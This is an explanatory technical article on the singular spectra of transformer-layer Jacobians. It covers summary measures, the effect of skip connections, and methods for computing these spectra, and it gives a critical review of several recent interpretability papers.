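# Jacobian spectra of neural network layers: what they measure and how they vary between inputs

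## What is a layer's Jacobian, and what do its singular values measure?

The Jacobian of a neural network layer is the matrix that relates a small change in the layer's input to the resulting change in its output. Its singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks small input changes along a set of perpendicular directions, with one factor for each direction. The list of these factors from largest to smallest is the singular spectrum.

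The mathematics is ordinary calculus and linear algebra. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) traces the theory to work from 2016 and 2017 on networks with random weights. Most attempts to measure Jacobians, or approximations to them, in large trained language models date from 2025 and 2026. One reason for the interest is that a trained model's weights are the same for every input, but its layers are nonlinear, so their Jacobians change with the input. The spectrum might therefore show how a model handles one kind of input differently from another.

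### From a layer to a matrix

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it to the stream rather than replacing it.

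A transformer layer, or block, has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part first normalises its input (rescales it to a standard size) and then adds its output to the stream. The old vector passes through unchanged along a route called the skip connection. If the vector h enters the block, h + f(h) comes out, where f is everything the block does apart from the skip connection.

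Now take any smooth function F from vectors to vectors, an input x and a small change e. The Jacobian J at x is the matrix for which

F(x + e) ≈ F(x) + Je

with an error that shrinks faster than e itself. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output number i changes when input number j alone changes. For a block of Llama 3.1 8B that makes 4,096 × 4,096 entries, nearly 17 million. The approximation holds around x and nowhere else in particular: as *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (2021) notes, the error grows as one moves away from the point at which one took the derivatives.

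When one function feeds into another, their Jacobians multiply. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives this rule as the matrix form of the chain rule. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive blocks therefore gives the Jacobian across all of them, called the cumulative Jacobian. The skip connection returns its input unchanged, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix I. The block Jacobian is therefore J = I + R, where R, the residual Jacobian, is the Jacobian of f alone.

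Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested how small a change must be for the formula to apply, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They displaced a single token's vector by a distance r and measured the resulting disturbance in later layers. If the response is linear, doubling r should double the disturbance, so the disturbance should grow as r to the power 1. In the middle of the network, they fitted a power of 0.993 ± 0.007. The relation broke down for very small r, because the model's 16-bit arithmetic cannot represent differences finer than about 0.0005 and rounding errors dominate. They report qualitatively the same behaviour in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. This is decent evidence that the linear approximation holds over a usable range of sizes, though only in two small models, and the fitted power describes only the size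 of the response, not its direction.

"The Jacobian of a block" can also refer to different matrices, because attention mixes tokens and a change to one token's vector can alter the output at later tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts pass one token's vector through the block on its own, so their Jacobian is as wide as the residual stream. For the attention part, Jaca and colleagues differentiate the outputs at all N tokens with respect to the inputs at all N tokens, so their matrix is N times as wide. The two matrices have different spectra, so comparisons of published numbers need to account for which one was used.

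### The ball and the ellipsoid

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as J = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … (the input directions), the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … (the output directions), and Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal. J maps each input direction to its own output direction and multiplies its length by the singular value, so Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. In their Stanford lecture slides *Singular Value Decomposition*, Boyd and Lall describe the matrix's action on a vector as measuring how much of the vector lies along each input direction, multiplying each amount by its singular value, and reassembling the results along the output directions.

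All changes to x of length at most r, for some small r, form a ball around x. The Jacobian turns this ball into an ellipsoid whose axes point along the output directions. Each axis has a half-length equal to r times its singular value. In two dimensions, with singular values of 2 and 0.5, a circle becomes an ellipse four times as long as it is wide.

A singular value above 1 therefore means that the layer amplifies a change along that input direction. Near 1, the change keeps its length, although its direction may well be different. Below 1, the change shrinks, and at exactly 0 it disappears, to first order. A block that added nothing to its input would have every singular value of J equal to 1 and every singular value of R equal to 0, so these are the natural reference values.

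Real changes rarely lie along one input direction, and when a change combines several, the components along directions with large singular values tend to dominate the output. Suppose a change of length 1 has a component of length 0.01 along a direction with singular value 300, and the rest lies along directions with singular value 0.5. After the layer, the small component has length 3 and the rest has length about 0.5.

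These lengths depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes doesn't change the singular values, which is convenient because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no preferred axes. But stretching some axes relative to others does change the singular values, which matters when comparing two conditions.

### Four summaries and what they leave out

Since a block has thousands of singular values, papers usually report a few numbers in their place.

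The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁, which is the largest factor by which any small change to the layer's input can grow. It does not indicate how many directions grow that much, or whether the changes that occur in practice have any component along v₁.

The mean-square gain measures the average case. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the dimension D. A unit change in a random direction has, on average, 1/D of its squared length along each input direction, so the mean-square gain is exactly the average squared length of the resulting output change. Jaca and colleagues call it "expected isotropic expansion" and describe it as an average stretching factor, but it is an average of squares, so a value of 4 corresponds to a typical stretch of 2. It doesn't show how unevenly the gain is spread over directions, and it treats every direction as equally likely,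 which may not be true of changes inside a working model.

The condition number, σ₁ divided by the smallest singular value, measures how far the ellipsoid is from a ball. Boyd and Lall derive it from the problem of recovering an input from an output, where the relative error in the recovered input can be as large as the relative error in the output multiplied by the condition number. Multiplying a matrix by ten leaves its condition number unchanged, so the condition number does not measure overall scale. It also depends on only two of the thousands of singular values, and the smaller of the two may be so close to zero that rounding error largely determines it.

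Effective rank estimates how many directions carry the response. It is the exponential of an entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. It equals D if all D singular values are equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero. It again doesn't depend on overall scale, and it doesn't depend on which directions are involved, so two Jacobians can have the same effective rank while responding to entirely different changes. Fernando and Guitchounts also compute a participation ratio, (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴, which has the same purpose and extremes but gives more weight to the largest values.

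To show the differences, the table applies the definitions to four invented spectra, each with 4,096 singular values.

| Spectrum | Spectral norm | Mean-square gain | Condition number | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| One 64, the rest 0 | 64 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| One 64, the rest 1 | 64 | 2.0 | 64 | about 128 | 4.0 |
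| One 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.9998 | infinite | 4,095 | 4,095 |

A layer that changes nothing and a layer that destroys all but one direction can have the same mean-square gain. The condition number is infinite whether a layer destroys all but one direction, as in the second row, or only one direction in 4,096. RMSNorm, a widely used form of normalisation, destroys only one. Jaca and colleagues give its Jacobian as a projection that removes the component of a change along x and divides everything else by the root-mean-square size of x. Leaving aside the learned weights, the Jacobian has one singular value of 0, and the rest are equal.

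For the third row, the two formulas give effective dimensions of about 128 and 4, even though none of the 4,096 directions has shrunk. An effective dimension means little unless the formula is stated, and even then it describes how the gain is distributed across directions, not how many of them pass through the layer.

Another way to count is to choose a cutoff in the spectrum. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a study of methods for breaking hidden states into interpretable features, does this for the Jacobian from a middle layer of the model Gemma-2-2B to its last layer, averaged over many prompts. The r directions with the largest singular values form the "live" space, and the researcher picks r. That choice is fairly arbitrary unless the spectrum drops sharply at some point, which gives a natural cutoff.

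### Eigenvalues are a different measurement

Much of the literature on stability uses eigenvalues, which are easy to confuse with singular values. An eigenvector of J is a nonzero vector x that J maps to a multiple of itself, so that Jx = λx, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which J scales it. Singular values also describe how J stretches vectors, but the output may point in a different direction from the input. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. For other matrices, the two can differ greatly. The textbook chapter *Eigenvalues and Singular Values* (2013) gives a three-by-three integer matrix with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3 and singular values of about 818, 2.5 and 0.003.

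A two-by-two example shows where the gap comes from. Let A be the matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.5). Although both its eigenvalues are 0.5, A is not a contraction. It halves the vector (1, 0) but sends (0, 1) to (3, 0.5), which is about three times as long. The singular values of A are about 3.08 and 0.08, since their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, 9.5, and their product is the absolute value of the determinant, 0.25.

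The matrix A is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, and it has only one eigenvector direction. Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the growth to misalignment between input and output directions. In A, the most amplified input direction is roughly (0.16, 0.99), and the corresponding output direction is roughly (0.99, 0.16), about 72 degrees away.

The eigenvalues of A describe what happens when A is applied many times. Applying A repeatedly to (0, 1) gives vectors of length 3.04, 3.01, 2.25, 1.50 and 0.94, and the length then keeps falling towards zero. A transformer doesn't repeat a block in this way, because each block has its own weights and acts once per pass. The eigenvalues of different blocks also don't combine in any simple way. The transpose of A, with rows (0.5, 0) and (3, 0.5), also has both eigenvalues at 0.5, but applying A and then its transpose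 is the same as applying a single matrix with eigenvalues of about 9.49 and 0.007, which can lengthen a vector more than ninefold. Spectral norms do give an upper bound on the combined stretching, since the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.

Eigenvalues can still be useful. *Eigenvalues and Singular Values* associates them with matrices that map a space to itself, and a block maps the residual stream to the residual stream. Eigenvalues also reflect rotation. A quarter turn of the plane and the identity both have singular values of 1 and 1, but the quarter turn's eigenvalues are the imaginary numbers i and −i. Fernando and Guitchounts, who find a great deal of rotation in trained models, argue that singular value decompositions hide it. The singular values alone do hide it, but the full decomposition retains it, because U, Σ and V together reproduce the matrix exactly.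 Their own "self-alignment" measure is computed from singular vectors, as the overlap between the leading input directions and the leading output directions.

Rotation is also different from non-normality, since a pure rotation is a normal matrix and amplifies nothing. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B both as strongly non-normal and as nearly pure rotators. Low self-alignment alone is compatible with either description, but the Henrici departure, which they also report, distinguishes them. It is √(Σσᵢ² − Σ|λᵢ|²) / √(Σσᵢ²), where σᵢ are the singular values and λᵢ the eigenvalues. It equals 0 for any rotation and 0.97 for A, close to its maximum of 1.

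### What the skip connection does to the spectrum

Adding the identity to a matrix adds exactly 1 to every eigenvalue. It would be convenient if the singular values of J = I + R were likewise one plus those of R, and they are not. Jaca and colleagues write out the reason. For a change e,

‖(I + R)e‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖Re‖² + 2 e·Re

and the last term, the dot product of the change with the block's response to it, can have either sign.

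When R has strength 0.9 on a change's direction, the change's length after the whole block depends on which way R's response points. If the response points the same way as the change, the two add up and the change leaves the block at 1.9 times its original length. If the response points the opposite way, they nearly cancel and the change leaves at 0.1 times its length. If the response is perpendicular, the factor is √(1 + 0.81), or about 1.35. R can act in one of these ways on every change if it is 0.9 times the identity, −0.9 times the identity, or 0.9 times a quarter turn in each pair of coordinates. The singular values of R are all 0.9 in each case, but the corresponding J multiplies the length of every change by 1.9, 0.1 or about 1.35, respectively.

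Cancellation of this kind probably happens in real models. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some feed-forward neurons and attention heads remove what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream by reading it and writing its negative. For instance, some neurons had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. Such a component can give R a large singular value and J a small one.

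Two standard, exact results follow from the definitions. First, no singular value of J can differ from 1 by more than the spectral norm of R, and a block with a weak response has a J close to the identity. Second, the mean-square gain of J equals 1 plus the mean-square gain of R plus 2/D times the trace of R (the sum of its diagonal entries). Only the trace term can be negative, and R's singular values don't determine it.

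Adding the identity to R can also hide what a block computes. Suppose the singular values of R range from 0.1 down to 0.000001, a condition number of 100,000. Those of J must then lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so its condition number is at most about 1.22. Fernando and Guitchounts say they analyse both matrices for this reason. J is the right matrix for studying what happens to a disturbance in the residual stream, and R for studying what the block itself contributes.

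A block usually has two skip connections, one around attention and one around the feed-forward part. If R₁ and R₂ are the Jacobians of these two parts without their skips, the chain rule gives J = (I + R₂)(I + R₁), so R = J − I = R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁. The product term R₂R₁ is the feed-forward part's response to the change in attention's output. A block's spectrum is therefore not the sum of its parts' spectra, even if differences in sign are ignored.

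### Sensitivity, not size or information

A Jacobian's spectrum describes how a layer responds to small changes around one input, not how large its output is. Adding a huge constant vector to a block's output makes the output larger but leaves the block's Jacobian unchanged. Doubling the input to RMSNorm halves each nonzero singular value but leaves the output unchanged, because RMSNorm divides by the size of the input. A larger spectral norm under some task therefore indicates greater sensitivity to small input changes, not necessarily a larger output.

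The spectrum does not measure the information in a layer. A singular value of 0.01 means the layer shrinks small changes in that direction a hundredfold, but in exact arithmetic multiplying by a hundred would restore them, and a later block may do that. Whether the information can be recovered in practice depends on how large the shrunken changes are compared with the noise. Boyd and Lall drop the small terms of a decomposition only when they fall well below the noise or error already present. In a network, the noise would include rounding error from 16-bit numbers. Measuring the information would also require knowing which inputs occur and how far apart they are, which cannot be determined from a Jacobian at a single point.

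Fernando and Guitchounts multiply the Jacobians of many blocks together, find that the product has a low effective rank, and take that rank as an upper limit on how many independent features one forward pass can carry from start to finish. The definition of effective rank does not support this. The spectrum with one singular value of 64 and 4,095 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of about 128, but a Jacobian with this spectrum passes on all 4,096 directions at full length or more. A limit on information would require showing that the remaining singular values are small compared with the noise, and effective rank cannot show this because it depends only on the proportions between singular values.

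## How is the spectrum of a transformer block computed?

A researcher first has to choose which Jacobian to compute. This choice differs between published studies, and it can change the spectrum more than the choice of algorithm does.

### Choosing the Jacobian

Given N tokens, a block turns N vectors of width D into N new ones. Differentiating the output at one token with respect to the input at one token gives a D × D matrix, one for each pair of tokens. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) work with these matrices in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. In a model with causal attention, the matrix is zero whenever the input token comes after the output token. Arranging all the matrices in a grid gives the ND × ND Jacobian of the whole sequence.

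Pairwise and whole-sequence matrices can give very different gains. If attention at the last of 1,000 tokens applies a matrix W to every input vector and averages the results, a change of length 1 to a single input vector changes the output by at most 0.001 times the spectral norm of W. A change of total length 1 spread equally over all 1,000 vectors, in the same direction, can change the output by as much as 0.032 times that norm, because the contributions add up. The spectral norm of the whole-sequence matrix is always at least as large as that of any pairwise matrix inside it.

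Aubry and colleagues leave out the skip connection, while Fernando and Guitchounts keep it. Within a single block, this choice only affects Jacobians whose input and output token are the same, because a skip connection carries each token's vector only to that token's own output. Switching between J and R means adding or subtracting the identity, which requires the full matrix and can't be done from a published list of singular values.

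The Jacobian also depends on the context given to the model. Fernando and Guitchounts run the block on a single token, so attention always gives that token a weight of 1, and their Jacobian omits any shift of attention between tokens. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, include context by running the first 57 tokens of each text through the model. They differentiate the last block's output at one token with respect to the middle block's output at the previous token, which gives a cumulative Jacobian across half the network rather than the Jacobian of one block.

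| Work | Function | Tokens | Skip connection | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubry and colleagues | one block | a token to itself or to a later one, in context | removed | D × D per pair |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | one block | a token to itself, alone | kept | D × D |
| Jaca and colleagues | attention part of a block | all to all | handled separately | ND × ND |
| Ostrow and colleagues | middle block to last block | a token to the next, in context | kept | D × D |

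"Jacobian" sometimes refers to a derivative with respect to the weights instead of the input. In *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance* (2026), it is the derivative of attention's output with respect to the query, key and value weight matrices. Its singular values describe how the output responds when training changes those weights, so they are not comparable with any of the singular values in the table.

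### Building the whole matrix

Deep learning software computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a forward pass. It offers two basic products, and neither requires the matrix J itself:

- A Jacobian-vector product takes a change v to the input and returns Jv, working from input to output.
- A vector-Jacobian product takes a vector w on the output side and returns Jᵀw, working backwards from output to input. Training uses the same backward computation.

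Computing Jv or Jᵀw, where J is the block's Jacobian, takes a small multiple of the compute of a forward pass. If v has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, Jv is column j of J. If w has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, Jᵀw is row i. Either way, D products give the full D × D Jacobian, and software can compute many of them in a batch. A standard routine then computes the Jacobian's singular value decomposition, which takes an amount of work that grows as D³.

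With several tokens in the context, either forward or backward passes can take much less computation than the other, depending on which derivatives are needed. D backward passes from one output token give its derivatives with respect to every input token, while D forward passes from one input token give the derivatives of every output token with respect to that input.

A Jacobian of width D = 4,096 takes up 67 MB at four bytes per entry (32-bit numbers), so a single matrix is easy to store. Fernando and Guitchounts compute 1,000 Jacobians in each of 32 layers, and storing all of them would take about 2.1 TB. Keeping only each matrix's singular values and a running average is enough, and the matrix itself can be discarded.

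For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the whole-sequence Jacobian is a 4,096,000 × 4,096,000 matrix and would take up 67 TB. The blocks where the input token comes after the output token are zero, but leaving them out still leaves about 34 TB. Decomposing the full matrix would take a billion times as much computation as decomposing the Jacobian for one token. Unlike attention, the feed-forward part treats each token separately, so its whole-sequence Jacobian consists of 1,000 separate D × D matrices, 67 GB in all, and its singular values are those of the 1,000 matrices pooled together.

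### Leading singular values without the matrix

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, had this problem with a very small network. They studied Tiny Recursive Models, which solve puzzles such as Sudoku by applying the same step over and over to an internal state. That state has 99,328 numbers, so the Jacobian of a single step would take up 39 GB, although the 6.8 million weights of their main model need only 27 MB. They computed the largest singular value and its two directions by power iteration, which goes as follows:

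1. Draw a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute y = Jv with a Jacobian-vector product. The length of y is the current estimate of σ₁.
3. Compute z = Jᵀy with a vector-Jacobian product.
4. Divide z by its length, use the result as the new v, and return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

At the end, v approximates the leading input direction, and y divided by its length approximates the leading output direction. *JIVE* (2026), a method for drawing more varied samples from generative models, uses the same procedure and explains why it works. J multiplies the component of v along each input direction by that direction's singular value, and Jᵀ multiplies it by the same value again as it maps it back to the input space. Each round therefore multiplies each component by its squared singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates.

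How quickly the iteration converges depends on the gap between the first two singular values. If v starts with equal components along the two leading singular directions and σ₂ is half of σ₁, ten rounds reduce the second component to about a millionth of the first. If σ₂ is instead 95% of σ₁, the second component is still 36% as large as the first after ten rounds, and v points about 20 degrees away from the true direction. The estimate of σ₁ is only 0.6% too low in that case, so a stable singular value is weak evidence that the direction has converged.

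Krishna and colleagues ran ten rounds with a tolerance of 0.001, and the estimate of σ₁ met their convergence criterion in 98.6% of 1,100 cases. They also compared the length of Jᵀu₁ with σ₁, which should be equal, and found them within 1.3% of each other in every case. This supports their spectral norms but is weaker evidence for their directions, since in the 95% example the two lengths agree to within 0.05% despite the 20-degree error. Comparing the whole vector Jᵀu₁ with σ₁v₁ is a stricter test. In the example, these vectors differ by 3% of σ₁, which is large given that the singular values are only 5% apart.

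To get the k largest singular values, one can run the iteration on k vectors at once and keep them perpendicular to each other, as *JIVE* does. Randomised singular value decomposition is a standard variant that needs few rounds:

1. Draw somewhat more than k random vectors, say k + 10, and apply J to each.
2. Turn the results into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Apply Jᵀ and then J to these columns and make them perpendicular again. Two or three repetitions are usually enough.
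4. Apply Jᵀ to the columns of Q, which gives the small matrix QᵀJ with k + 10 rows.
5. Decompose this small matrix. Its k largest singular values approximate those of J.

For k = 100 and two repetitions, this takes 660 products, compared with 4,096 for the full matrix of a block with D = 4,096. The reduction is modest for one token, but the computation for a whole sequence would be infeasible without it.

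The Lanczos method gets more out of each product than power iteration does, because it keeps the vectors from all earlier steps and finds the best approximation among their combinations. Each step applies JᵀJ to the newest vector, subtracts the components along the earlier vectors so that the result is perpendicular to them, and rescales it to length 1. The coefficients from m steps form an m × m matrix with nonzero entries only on and next to its diagonal, and the square roots of its largest eigenvalues approximate the largest singular values of J. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, which can produce spurious copies of a singular value unless the program makes them perpendicular again. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses 2k Lanczos steps to approximate the top k directions, with a vector-Jacobian product followed by a Jacobian-vector product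 at each step. Its Jacobian is a derivative with respect to the weights, but the algorithm would be the same for a block's Jacobian.

Apart from rounding error, power iteration and both of these methods can only underestimate the leading singular values, and they tend to be less accurate when those values are close together. Using a small, fixed number of rounds could therefore make the leading values appear to differ between two conditions when only the smaller singular values do. None of the three methods gives the smallest singular value, so computing the condition number still requires the full matrix or a separate method.

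### Random probes for the average gain

One can estimate the mean-square gain by averaging the squared length of Jv over K random unit vectors v, without decomposing J. This also works for a whole sequence, because each sample needs only one Jacobian-vector product and a vector of length ND.

The number of probes needed depends on the spectrum. Derived here from the definitions, the relative standard error of the estimate with K probes is about √(2/(KP)), where P is the participation ratio of J and is well below D. With P = 400, 50 probes give the mean-square gain to about 1%. If the spectrum has one singular value of 64 and 4,095 singular values of 1, P is about 4. Fifty probes then leave an error of about 10%, and reaching 1% would take about 5,000 probes, more than the 4,096 products that give the whole matrix. The error is larger because most random vectors have only a small component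 along the one direction that carries half the gain. Fewer probes are needed if the leading directions are first found by one of the methods above, their squared singular values are summed, and random probes are used only for the rest. In this example, handling the direction with gain 64 separately lets a single probe give the total to about 1%.

The same probes can be used to estimate the trace of R and the participation ratio. The average of v · Rv is the trace of R divided by D, the term that links the mean-square gains of J and R. Applying a vector-Jacobian product to each Jv gives JᵀJv, whose average squared length is Σσᵢ⁴/D and is used to compute the participation ratio. Effective rank depends on the logarithm of every singular value, so the simplest way to get it is still to compute the full matrix.

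### Precision and checks

Ostrow and colleagues compute exact Jacobians in four language models, with 768 matrices for each model, but keep only the 100 largest singular values of each matrix because the rest may be noisy. By Weyl's inequality, an error matrix E can shift any singular value by as much as the spectral norm of E, which matters most for the small ones. Suppose the largest singular value, σ₁, is 300 and the arithmetic introduces an error of one millionth of that, which is plausible with 32-bit numbers. Singular values near 1 are then accurate to about 0.0003, but a value of 0.0001 is meaningless. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format, each rounding step can introduce a relative error of 0.4%. An error of 0.4% of σ₁ would be 1.2, enough to obscure every singular value near 1.

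Fernando and Guitchounts convert the block to 32-bit numbers before differentiating, and Krishna and colleagues do the same with their recursive step. Krishna and colleagues also switch off TF32, a setting under which graphics processors multiply 32-bit matrices at reduced precision, and avoid fused attention routines, which are faster in ordinary use. The result is the Jacobian of a slightly different model from the 16-bit one that people run. There is no good alternative, because rounding to 16 bits turns a smooth function into tiny steps, and the derivative of a step is zero or undefined.

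Computing singular values as square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ also loses precision. A singular value 10,000 times smaller than σ₁ becomes an eigenvalue 100 million times smaller than the largest, which is below the resolution of 32-bit arithmetic. Decomposing J directly avoids this loss.

Finite differences provide an independent check on the derivative. Moving the input by a small step h along v in both directions gives the estimate (F(x + hv) − F(x − hv)) / 2h, which should be close to Jv. The estimate is inaccurate if h is so large that the curvature of F matters, or so small that rounding error does, as Jaca and colleagues found with 16-bit arithmetic. For a function that curves on the scale of its input, the best step in 32-bit arithmetic is around 0.5% of the input's size and gives four or five correct digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, the best step should give about ten. Trying several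 steps is useful because halving h should cut the discrepancy by a factor of four until rounding error dominates.

The data in Krishna and colleagues allow a rough version of this check. They moved the state by a ten-thousandth of its length along the computed leading direction and ran the real model for one step. On puzzles that the model had already solved, the median growth in their main attention model was 24.4-fold, while the median computed spectral norms for two groups of puzzles were 26.8 and 26.9. Growth was 6.6-fold in a version without attention, against computed norms of 6.4 and 6.7, and 21.1-fold in a second attention model, against 17.6 and 19.0. To first order, growth cannot exceed the spectral norm at the same state, so the excess in the second attention model presumably arises because the medians come from different sets of states. The agreement is still close enough to suggest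 that the computed derivatives describe how these models respond to small changes.

Code that computes a model's outputs correctly can still give the wrong derivatives. The code of the recursive models contained instructions that stop derivatives from flowing through parts of the computation. Krishna and colleagues had to remove these instructions because they would have changed the Jacobian without changing the outputs.

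### Golden's detached Jacobian

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) deliberately uses such instructions to obtain a matrix that reproduces a model's output, rather than one that predicts how the output changes.

The method relies on many transformer operations having the form A(x)·x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input x. Normalisation divides x by a number computed from x. An activation function such as Swish multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. Attention takes a weighted sum of vectors that are linear in the inputs, with weights that also depend on the inputs. Golden runs the model on a given text, freezes every factor A(x) at the value it takes there, and differentiates the frozen model with respect to its input. Because the models in question have no constant terms in their linear layers, the frozen model is linear, and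 multiplying its Jacobian by the input gives the output exactly. Golden calls this the detached Jacobian, after the software instruction that does the freezing. It contains one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding the results gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

The reconstruction has a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models of the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. Its largest model is a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Computing the matrices for an eight-token text in Llama 3.2 3B takes about ten seconds on one GPU. For longer texts, Golden uses the Lanczos method, which yields the top 16 singular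 vectors for up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B.

A one-variable example shows how freezing changes the derivative. The simplest form of Swish is f(x) = x·s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 2 the frozen factor s is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives f(2) = 1.762 exactly. The true derivative is 1.091, because increasing x also increases s. When x rises from 2 to 2.1, f rises by 0.109, as the true derivative predicts, whereas the frozen factor predicts 0.088. The difference is greater for RMSNorm, where the true Jacobian removes any change along x, while the detached one, leaving aside the learned weights, scales every direction equally. In attention, freezing ignores how a change in the input alters where each token attends. Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian holds only at the exact input, not near it. Its singular values therefore do not measure sensitivity and cannot replace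 those of J in a study of how a block amplifies small changes.

Exact reconstruction is also weak evidence that a matrix describes how the network works. For any nonzero input x and output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, but it contains no information about the network beyond that one input and output. Golden's approach also leaves a choice of what to freeze. The feed-forward part of a Llama model multiplies two quantities that both depend on x, and freezing either one (along with the nonlinear factor inside Swish) gives a different matrix with the same output. The value of the detached Jacobian depends on whether the chosen freezing reflects how the model works, which the small reconstruction error cannot show.

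The detached Jacobians have very steep spectra. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token is 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so in the Llama model all the other directions together have about 6% of the leading direction's squared gain. Later tokens have higher values. The stable rank of the Jacobian from the input to a given layer falls steadily with depth, while that of single layers has a peak near the end of the network. A stable rank near 1, like a low effective rank, doesn't show that the other directions carry nothing, so Golden's conclusion that the models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces goes too far.

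Golden also translates singular vectors into words by matching input directions against the model's input vectors for tokens and passing output directions through its output matrix. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its leading output directions decode to candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "first", and its input directions decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", among others with no clear relation to the text. In Qwen 3 14B, the decoded words become intelligible by about layer 25. Across the 100 phrases, Golden counts 21 where the leading output direction in both Llama and Qwen decodes to common, grammatically likely next words, and 38 where Qwen's further directions include related words in other languages, mostly Chinese. These counts rest on one author's groupings of word lists, without a comparison against random directions, but the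 match with the predicted word is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The method partly guarantees this match, because the matrices' contributions have to add up to the output vector, and when one direction dominates a matrix, that matrix's contribution will usually point along it.

In a steering experiment, Golden computes the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to the token vectors of an unrelated text, and mixes the result into that layer. Llama 3.1 8B then continues a sentence about visiting Arizona with a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes the success of three such pilot examples, each in a different model, as evidence that the matrix captures semantic content. But a matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends most inputs to nearly the same output direction, so the procedure may do little more than add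 a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector. Comparing the procedure with adding such a vector would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

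## Which parts of a block amplify changes, and which shrink them?

In Llama, Qwen and most similar language models, the skip connection around each half of a block also bypasses the normalisation, so the Jacobian of one half is

I + J_F J_norm

where J_norm is the Jacobian of the normalisation and J_F that of attention or the feed-forward part. Both factors have explicit formulas, which show where the input enters.

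Jaca and colleagues measured each part of a block separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of width 1,536. They report qualitatively identical results for Phi-4-mini. They argue from these measurements that language models behave chaotically, meaning that their states stay within bounds while nearby states separate exponentially fast. In their account, attention and the feed-forward part stretch small changes, while normalisation and the skip connection limit the stretching.

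### The feed-forward part

Both models use a gated design called SwiGLU. For a normalised input x, it computes

F(x) = W_down (s ⊙ u), with s = SiLU(W_gate x) and u = W_up x

where SiLU is the simplest form of Swish and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of s and u belongs to one hidden neuron. Since both vectors depend on x, the product rule gives two terms:

J_F = W_down [diag(s) W_up + diag(d) W_gate], with d = u ⊙ SiLU′(W_gate x)

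The three weight matrices are the same for every input, so the input affects J_F only through s and d, which each hold one number for each of the layer's thousands of neurons. Suppose a neuron's entry in W_gate x is 2 and its entry in u is 3. Then s is 1.76 and d is 3 × 1.09 = 3.27. If another input changes the gate entry to −2 and leaves the u entry at 3, s becomes −0.24 and d becomes −0.27, so the neuron's two contributions to the Jacobian are about 7 and 12 times smaller in magnitude.

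Jaca and colleagues find a spectral norm above 1 in every layer. The mean-square gain also exceeds 1 in all but the first few layers, so the amplification isn't confined to a few directions. This gain increases towards the last layers, as do the average squares of s and d.

They also derive an estimate of the mean-square gain that doesn't require computing the Jacobian:

gain ≈ ‖W_down‖² (‖W_gate‖² · mean(d²) + ‖W_up‖² · mean(s²)) / (D·M)

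Here ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, M is the number of hidden neurons, and the means are over neurons. The Jacobian is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per neuron, so its squared size has a term for each neuron and cross terms for each pair. The estimate drops the cross terms, on the assumption that their signs vary and they mostly cancel. It also treats all neurons as having weights of the same size and ignores any overlap between a neuron's gate weights and its up weights.

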